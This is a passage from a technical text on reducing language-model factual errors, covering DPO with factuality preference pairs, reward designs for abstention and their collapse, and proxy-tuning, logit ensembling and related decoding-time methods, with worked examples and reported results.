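DPO relies on the link, derived earlier, between a reward $r$ and its KL-penalised optimum $q$: $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ plus the constant $\beta\log Z$, where $p$ is the old distribution. It adds an assumption about the judges, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

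$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Subtracting the rewards cancels $\beta\log Z$, the only term that would require a sum over every possible answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's actual choice:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_w)}{p(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{q(y_l)}{p(y_l)}\right)$$

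*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicitly, through the comparison with $p$.

In the brain example, $q$ equals $p$ at the start, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 1, a step of size 1 raises the true answer's logit by 0.5, lowers the myth's by 0.5 and leaves the logit of "I don't know" unchanged. The myth's probability falls from 0.60 to about 0.38, the true answer's rises from 0.30 to about 0.52, and that of "I don't know" stays at about 0.10. This step lowers only the logit of the answer ranked lower, whereas a supervised step would have lowered the logit of every answer except the target.

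If judges prefer the true answer to the myth 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the odds of the true answer against the myth are nine times what they were before preference training, or 4.5 to 1. If judges always prefer the true answer, the loss has no minimum, and further training keeps raising those odds. Because the loss depends only on the odds, it can fall in a network with shared weights even as the true answer becomes less probable, as long as the myth's probability falls by a larger factor.

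### Preference pairs from checked claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to make long answers more accurate without human labels. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split these texts into claims, and one of two methods scored each claim.

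The reference method used a small fact-checking model to compare each claim with Wikipedia. A text's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The confidence method used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one, and the text's score was the average over its claims. Every two texts for the same prompt then formed a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred.

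Like other labels based on a model's confidence, these scores can't distinguish a myth from the truth. If the brain model answers "ten percent" 60% of the time, a text stating the myth and a text stating the truth both score 0.60, because both claims lead to the same question.

These were the average numbers of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on new people and medical conditions:

| Training | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
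|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, reference pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on reference pairs led the model to make fewer false claims and more true ones, while training on confidence pairs reduced both. Llama 1 gained less on the medical questions, where confidence pairs raised its false claims from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer. The fact-checking method that ranked the reference pairs also graded the results, so the model might have learned to exploit the method's mistakes. But human raters found a similar improvement, judging 58% of the claims in Llama 1's biographies correct before training on reference pairs and 85% after.

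### When an answer is worth giving

A ranking by the share of true claims doesn't say when a model should decline to answer. A reward can, if it treats errors and abstentions differently. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $c$. If the chance of being right is $a$, answering earns on average

$$a - c(1-a)$$

This is more than zero, the reward for abstaining, only if

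$$a > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers means that answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.2 by answering under the first penalty and -0.6 under the second.

The brain model gives "ten percent" a probability of 0.60. If it treated that as its chance of being right, it would state the myth if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 and abstain if the penalty were 3. Its real chance of being right is zero. Training can correct this mismatch because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on the probability the model gave it.

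Ordinary benchmarks set $c$ to zero, so the threshold is also zero, and even a guess at Kalai's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an abstention below a fair answer with some false details.

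They conclude that adding separate tests for false answers won't be enough, because on all the other tests a model that guesses whenever it is unsure would still outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains. They propose that mainstream benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is the formula above solved for $c$. A single model could then be the best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated one. If the threshold is hidden, which model is best depends on the unstated penalty.

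*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) makes the case again. The proof concerns test scores, and the link to how developers train their models is an argument about incentives. Experiments that train models with this kind of scoring as the reward give more direct evidence.

### Rewarding abstention above error

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a two-way reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is

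$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. If a group consists of one abstention and one error, the two-way reward gives both −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of 1 and the error an advantage of −1.

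The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions (CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Refusal examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| No | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
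| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Refusal examples | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Yes | Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Without documents, the three-way reward mostly turned errors into abstentions and hardly changed the number of correct answers. With documents, it also increased correct answers, though by about half as much as the two-way reward did. It produced 8 points fewer correct answers than the two-way reward and 29 points fewer errors.

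### Estimating what the model knows

The three-way reward treats all abstentions alike, even on questions the model could have answered. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one is correct, the question counts as known, and abstaining is penalized as much as an error. If none is correct, abstaining receives a reward of 1.

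KARL's definition of knowledge is generous. A model that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of giving at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and whenever it does, KARL penalizes it for abstaining.

KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward that gives no credit for abstaining, so that the model practises answering before it learns to decline. If all the questions in the first stage use that reward, the model stops abstaining altogether, and the second stage can't bring abstentions back because none appear among the samples.

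*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the rewards for answers as well as for abstentions. It defines the model's confidence $s$ as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The reward is $1 - 0.5(1-s)^2$ for a correct answer and $-1 - 0.5s^2$ for an error. The reward for an error is therefore about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3.

The reward for abstaining depends on the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. CalibraRL estimates this probability with Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior and counting the right and wrong answers in the group. With one right answer and five wrong ones, the probability is 94% and the reward for abstaining is 0.44, while with five right and one wrong, the probability is 6% and the reward is −0.44.

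Both studies tested their methods on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The KARL experiment used Llama 3.1 8B without documents, and the CalibraRL experiment used Llama 3 8B with five Wikipedia passages per question.

| Experiment | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARL | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| KARL | Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| KARL | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
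| KARL | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| CalibraRL | None | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| CalibraRL | Two-way reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| CalibraRL | Three-way reward | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with the three-way reward, KARL produced 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more errors. It is the better choice only if avoiding an error is worth less than gaining 1.5 correct answers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the tradeoff was much better, with 18.7 points more correct answers and 5.5 points more errors. With Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, KARL added more errors (19.1 points) than correct answers (14.4 points).

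On Natural Questions, CalibraRL instead lowered errors by 7.3 points and correct answers by 7.2 points, so with a penalty of 1 per error it scored almost the same as the three-way reward. The Llama model answered less often but was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The method did better with Qwen2.5 7B. Averaged over three test sets, errors fell from 22.9% to 19.2% and correct answers rose from 38.3% to 40.0%.

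The three-way reward gave very different results across experiments. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without documents, Wei and colleagues reported 25% abstentions and Gao and colleagues reported 54%. In theory the reward sets a threshold of 50% in both cases, so the abstention rate must also depend on other details of the training.

### Long answers

Declining to answer is crude when only some of the claims in a long answer are doubtful. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use supervised fine-tuning, rather than a reward, to train models to drop the doubtful claims. The model reasons about the question in steps, and an automatic checker compares the claims in each step with search results. Each step gets a label, "reliable" or "unreliable", according to the share of its claims that the results support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out or soften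 whatever came from unreliable steps. The model is then trained on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so in use it has to produce the labels itself.

The main measure combines the share and number of supported claims. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 61.5 to 71.8 across five test sets. Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards reached about 68, and training the model to abstain from whole answers reduced the score to 24.2.

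In three Qwen3 models, the method made answers 56–63% shorter. The combined score can understate that loss because it gives no extra credit for supported claims beyond an expected number. GPT-5 also both rewrote the training answers and did the grading. Still, the models seem to use their labels, since answers got longer when Luo and colleagues switched some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" and shorter when they did the opposite.

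### How error penalties can silence a model

Gao and colleagues found that the three-way reward can also fail completely. Early in training, many groups of answers contained only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earned the higher reward. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

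In August 2026, a paper explained why the KL penalty may not prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, treat the decision to answer as a choice with probability $g$ and logit $v$, where $g = \sigma(v)$. Let $m$ be the average reward for answering, $a - c(1-a)$, and let $v_0$ be the logit before training. The gradient of the KL-penalised objective is

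$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = g(1-g)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the original. The factor $g(1-g)$ multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As the model answers less often, the pull that should make it answer again therefore weakens along with the reward signal.

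If each question had its own logit, this would do little harm. The model would learn to answer where $m$ is positive and abstain where it is negative, except in a small band around the threshold. But a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so losses on hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

In one of the paper's simulations, the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the other half. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which puts the threshold for answering at 82%. The average reward per question is −1.48 for answering everything, about 0.23 for answering only the easy half, and 0 for never answering. The simulated model learned never to answer. Its average reward rose from well below zero to zero, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

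The collapse can happen only when answering every question loses points on average, which is common on hard questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 frontier models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and so scored below zero with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and one is wrong. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. When answers are this rare, every penalty works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would then train the model to answer questions it gets right only 51% of the time.

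Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B on two sets of factual questions, using a different algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 new questions that the model could answer well. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

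A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered, reaching a median of 1.0 again. The researchers ran this larger experiment only once, with training questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They also limited the model's first token to answering or refusing, so refusals in free text remain untested.

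They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty for wrong answers was 1 and its training questions were probably easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. This is plausible but uncertain, because even when given documents, the Llama model before TruthRL training gave more wrong answers than right ones on three of the four test sets. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, though.

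### Answering first and abstaining later

Che and colleagues' fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns a reward of $\alpha + 1 - (1-s)^2$, and an error earns $1 - s^2$. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use, withholding answers that fall below it. The same trained model can therefore be used with different penalties for errors.

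If the chance of being right is $a$, the average reward changes with the reported confidence $s$ at a rate of $2(a-s)$, so it is highest when $s = a$. This gradient doesn't fade when $s$ is near zero, unlike the gradient for the decision to answer.

The bonus $\alpha$ for being correct has to be greater than 1. Without the bonus, a model that reports its confidence accurately gets an average reward of 0.79 on a question it answers correctly 30% of the time and 0.91 on one it answers correctly 10% of the time. It could therefore increase its reward by answering hard questions less accurately and lowering its reported confidence to match. With $\alpha = 2$, the average rewards are 1.39 and 1.11, so the model gets more reward for the question it answers correctly more often.

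In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. The confidence in these experiments came from a simple linear readout of the model's activations. Che and colleagues have not tested confidence stated in words. They cite a finding that such statements track how committed a model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

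## Adding another model's output distribution during generation

Preference and reward training change a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and combine the model's output distribution with another model's each time a program picks a token. There are two basic ways to combine distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, a weighted average of the probabilities and a weighted product:

$$P_{\text{average}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(y), \qquad P_{\text{product}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i Q_i(y)^{w_i}$$

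The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and $Z$ normalises the product. With two models at equal weight, the product multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and normalises. This is the same as averaging the models' logits before applying softmax. Suppose a corrective model answers the brain question correctly 80% of the time:

| Answer | Brain model | Corrective model | Average | Product |
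|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Virtually all of it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The two rules nearly agree here, but they differ widely when one model gives an answer a probability close to zero. If the corrective model gave the myth a probability of only 0.0001 and moved the rest to "I don't know", the average would still leave the myth at 0.30, while the product would lower it to about 0.01. In an equal-weight average, an answer keeps at least half of the probability that either model gives it. In a product, one factor close to zero makes the result close to zero, so a single model can nearly eliminate an answer, whether that answer is true or false.

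*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relates the difference between the average and the product to the direction of the KL divergence. The average is the distribution $P$ that minimises the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,P)$, which is large when $P$ gives too little probability to answers that are likely under $Q_i$. The product minimises the weighted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_i)$, which is large when $P$ gives too much probability to answers that are unlikely under $Q_i$.

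They also point out that a program that draws answers at random from the average of two models' distributions can't be right more often than the better model. In the brain example it is right 55% of the time, halfway between 30% and 80%. This limit doesn't apply to a program that always picks the most probable answer. Suppose one model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another, and a second model does the reverse. If each question has only two possible answers, each model gets one question right, but their average gives the true answer 0.65 on both, so it gets both right.

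Chan and colleagues combined the output distributions from two prompts for one model, or from two models given one prompt, and scored random samples from the result. Multiplying the distributions, or using a similar rule, generally worked better than averaging them, and often better than the stronger prompt or model alone. The main exception was a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the closest of their five tasks to a test of factual knowledge.

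### Averaging with a store of text

The second distribution can come from a collection of text instead of a neural network's weights. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced nearest-neighbour language models, which average a model's distribution with one computed from such a collection. They ran the model over the collection once and, for every token, stored the model's activations for the preceding text as a key and the token as a value.

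When the model writes, a program compares its current activations with the keys and retrieves the closest 1,024 entries. Each retrieved token gets a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the activations. The program adds up the weights of identical tokens, normalises them into a distribution $p_{\text{store}}$ and computes

$$p(y) = \lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

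A token missing from the retrieved entries has zero probability under $p_{\text{store}}$. The average can still give it a nonzero probability, but a product would always give it zero.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training on all 3 billion tokens lowered it to 15.17, but training on only the 100 million and putting the 3 billion in the store lowered it to 13.73. The store helped most with rare patterns, such as facts, names and sentences that nearly repeat stored ones.

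A developer can update the store without training. When the researchers gave a Wikipedia model a store of books, its perplexity on new books fell from 34.84 to 20.47. They swapped whole collections, though, and did not test correcting single facts.

The effect of such a correction would depend on $\lambda$. The best value was 0.25 when the store was built from the model's training text, and 0.65 when the model had to adapt to a new kind of text. If the store gave the true answer about the brain a probability of 1, the answer's combined probability would be 0.475 with $\lambda$ at 0.25, barely above the myth's 0.45, and 0.755 with $\lambda$ at 0.65. For a birthday the model never learned, even a $\lambda$ of 0.25 would make the stored date far more probable than any other date. But the program retrieves similar text whether or not it is true, so a store full of the ten percent myth would make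 the myth more probable.

### Adding what a small model learned

Another approach adds a correction to the logits. The simplest version adds the same numbers every time, which developers can do even with some models whose weights they can't see. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) found that a fixed offset can encourage a format or a shorter answer, but can't supply the correct value for a particular question. For example, an offset that favored "virtually all of it" over "ten percent" would correct the answer to the brain question but make the answer to the iceberg question wrong.

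A small model can supply an offset that changes with the text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two of them, an "expert" fine-tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on undesirable text. If their logits are $z^+$ and $z^-$ and the large model's are $z$, the combined distribution is

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method first discards tokens that the large model considers unlikely, so that the small models can't bring them back. The researchers kept the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If the brain model's answers were single tokens, this filter would keep the myth and the truth and drop "I don't know". DExperts reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to about 12%, even with small models much smaller than the one they steered.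 The experiments covered toxicity and sentiment, not truth.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the formula to general post-training. In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. Adding the difference in logits multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before tuning:

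| Answer | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Virtually all of it | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The combination is right more often than the small tuned model, because the large model was less attached to the myth to begin with.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, reached the same formula from reinforcement learning and called it emulated fine-tuning. By the same link between rewards and KL-penalised training that DPO uses, any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward. With $\beta$ at 1, that reward is

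$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(y)}$$

Emulated fine-tuning measures this reward on a small model and applies it to a large one, so the ratio serves as the likelihood in a Bayesian update.

The paper's example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities. The small tuned model has been trained to answer with a place, so it favors the cities over the year, but it doesn't single out the right city. The large untuned model gives high probability to the right year and the right city. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's to the small untuned model's lowers the year and affects the two cities about equally, so the result is the right city.

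Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derived a general rule for such sums. They looked for the distribution $P$ that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. If the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to a positive number $\Lambda$, collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_i) = \Lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*) - \log Z\big], \qquad P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i Q_i(y)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}$$

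Only $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$ depends on $P$, so the minimum is at $P = P^*$. With positive weights, $P^*$ is the ordinary product. Proxy-tuning uses weights of 1 for the large model, 1 for the small tuned model and −1 for the small untuned one, so it stays close to the first two and moves away from the third. In the brain example, the large model's own distribution scores 0.18 on this sum, the small tuned model's scores −0.20, and the combination reaches the minimum of −0.23. If the weights added up to a negative number, the method would instead maximise a KL divergence, which has no useful solution.

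The full theorem also lets the weights differ from token to token. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to derive a "union", which takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token and then normalises. This prevents one model from vetoing a token by giving it a low probability, but a false answer can remain likely even if only one model gives it a high probability.

### True answers and informative ones

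Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions often invite a common misconception. They steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version as the small pair. Two classifiers labeled whether each free-form answer was true and whether it was informative. Declining to answer can count as true because it asserts nothing false, but it tells the user little. The last column shows accuracy on a multiple-choice version.

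| Model | True | Informative | Both | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 56.9% | 90.7% | 49.1% | 38.6% |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 90.5% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| 13B, directly tuned | 87.3% | 93.0% | 80.4% | 61.6% |
| 70B, untuned | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% | 42.3% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 68.3% |

At 70 billion parameters, the proxy-tuned model gave true answers 6.5 percentage points more often than Meta's directly tuned model, and informative answers 1 point less often. Declining to answer therefore explains little of its advantage in truthfulness. The researchers suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve more knowledge, which would fit the evidence that fine-tuning can make a model forget facts.

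On multiple-choice questions, however, direct tuning scored 9 points higher. The small chat model used as the expert scored 81.3% on its own for answers that were both true and informative, so adding the much larger model raised that score by less than 4 points.

The small pair may have mostly added a cautious way of answering. The words that proxy-tuning promoted most were common in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Some of this caution could come from the prompt, because only the chat models were instructed not to share false information. In the small pair, only the tuned model received this instruction, so the difference between the two models includes its effect. The directly tuned models also received it, so comparing proxy-tuning with them is fairer than comparing it with the untuned models.

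The models gave more true answers each time the researchers raised the correction strength $\alpha$, from 0.2 up to 2. The share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$ and then fell, probably because the models declined to answer more often.

### Does a small model's correction suit a large one?

The sum exactly matches direct tuning only if tuning would change the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's, apart from a constant added to every logit. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states a similar condition for its version, which multiplies the difference by an adjustable strength. If the change from direct tuning isn't linear in the logits, no strength will reproduce it.

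*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) proved a looser guarantee for a related method, which trains a model to output the reward directly. If the KL divergence between the old base model and its replacement is at most $\varepsilon$, and the reward is not too extreme, the divergence between the two corrected models is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the new model differs most from the old one, which is also when it has the most new knowledge.

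The assumption should fail for abstention. Suppose a large model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.70, a wrong answer 0.20 and "I don't know" 0.10. A small model that never learned the fact gives them 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Refusal training correctly changes the small model's probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the same ratios and renormalizing gives 0.25, 0.04 and 0.71, so the large model now declines a question it could have answered.

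Experiments suggest that a model's manner of answering transfers more easily than specialist skill. Mitchell and colleagues found that combining a large untuned model with the tuned and untuned versions of a small model closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small and large tuned models, averaged over three model families. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on only 61% of a test set. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4's judgment was correct in 77% of them.

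Specialist training transferred less well. Liu and colleagues steered the large Llama models with a 7-billion-parameter model given extensive further training on code. With ten attempts per problem, this small expert alone solved 68.9% of the problems in one programming test and 53.6% in another. Adding the 70-billion-parameter model changed the scores to 70.7% and 50.6%, while adding the 13-billion-parameter model lowered both. Directly tuned 70-billion-parameter models reached 89.2% and 67.6%.

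Adding the large model did improve accuracy on the factual questions of TriviaQA. A small model trained on the task scored 55.8%, and combining it with the 70-billion-parameter model through proxy-tuning raised this to 62.7%, almost level with full tuning of the large model at 63.1%. Proxy-tuning may preserve knowledge better than full tuning does, but LoRA, a more limited way of changing the weights that trains small added matrices, scored much higher than either, at 75.3%.

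New facts transferred only weakly from a small model to GPT-3.5. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about recent events, and its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%. They used the difference between its output distributions before and after this training to steer GPT-3.5, whose own training data ended before the events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, about a quarter of the small model's gain. The correction helped even though the small model was still much less accurate than GPT-3.5.

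*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from another developer's OLMo 2 family. The combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

Subtraction removes any false belief of the small model that tuning left unchanged. If the small model gives the ten percent myth a probability of 0.70 both before and after tuning, the ratio is 1 and the large model's probability for the myth is unchanged before normalisation. An ordinary product with the small tuned model would instead weight the myth by the full 0.70. A falsehood that the small model learns during tuning does carry over. If bad labels raise the myth from 0.20 to 0.60, the large model's probability for it triples before normalisation. Tuning that only makes the small model more confident could also do some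 harm, by raising the probability of whichever answer it already favored.

One remedy is to add the large model's logits to the small model's during training, so that the small model learns to correct the combined output. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) does this but warns against giving the large model too much weight in training, because the small model may then absorb the large model's errors and learn less from the correction data.

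### Vocabularies and running costs

A program can add two models' logits only if each position refers to the same token in both models. The Llama 2 models share a vocabulary, but models from different developers usually split text differently. One model might treat "virtually" as a single token where another uses two. Both *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* and Chan and colleagues solve this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. The probability of a piece of text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. Computing this sum exactly takes a lot of computation, so Chan and colleagues approximate it by tracking only some of the sequences.

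Proxy-tuning also runs three models for every token. When Liu and colleagues ran them one after another, generation took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned 13-billion-parameter model, and 1.5 times as long as with a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model. A trial version that ran the three in parallel was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but needed three processors instead of one.

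Speculative decoding also speeds up generation. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, the other models check them all at once, and the program keeps the draft up to the first token that the full sum would not have chosen. Mitchell and colleagues used this to raise the speed of a 70-billion-parameter combination from about 6 tokens a second to as many as 15 without changing its answers. Chijiwa and colleagues replace the pair of small models with a single reward model and report accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning.

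All these methods need the large model's probabilities, which companies often hide or show only for a few top tokens. GPT-3.5's interface showed the top five, so the test on recent events used multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

### When likely tokens make an unlikely answer

As with posterior adjustment, combining probabilities one token at a time can give a very different result from combining the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose one model outputs "It is ten percent" 60% of the time and "Virtually all of it" 40% of the time. A second model outputs "It is unknown" 60% of the time and "Virtually all of it" 40% of the time. Multiplying the whole-answer probabilities leaves only "Virtually all of it", the one answer both models give. Multiplying token by token usually produces "It" first, because that is the more likely first word in both models. After "It is", the models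 have no continuation in common, so the program has to choose a token to which at least one model assigns a very low probability.

Chan and colleagues saw this with GPT-2, an early language model, and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product of the two distributions should favor people who were both. Compared with the whole-answer product, the token-by-token version gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The researchers also scored 200 completions using a prompt that directly specified someone who was both a physicist and an author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-answer product but only 0.09 with the token-by-token one.

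Emulated fine-tuning has the same weakness. Its theory concerns whole answers, but Mitchell and colleagues normalise after every token because they can't add up the probabilities of all possible answers. The small pair can also produce extreme ratios for rare tokens, whose probabilities are often poorly estimated. Ignoring the large model's adjustment for the least likely 5% of the small tuned model's distribution reduced factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but ignoring it for the least likely 10% raised them to 0.352.

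Chan and colleagues approximate the whole-answer product more closely by copying or dropping partial answers based on how much support each has from both models, as Zhao and colleagues did. Closer approximations of products usually went with higher accuracy, so the extra computation helped. This was not the case for averages, as the limit on an average's accuracy would predict.

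## Contrasting a model with a weakened version of itself

Proxy-tuning corrects a large model using the difference between two small models' predictions, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of a weakened version of the model being corrected. The weakened version can be a smaller relative, an early layer of the same network, a copy trained to make errors, or the same model with part of its prompt missing. If it favors the model's mistakes more strongly than the model does, subtracting its predictions should make the true answer more probable.

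Let $p$ be the full model's output distribution and $p_{\text{weak}}$ the weakened one. A common form of the score is

$$s(y) = \log p(y) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(y)\big]$$

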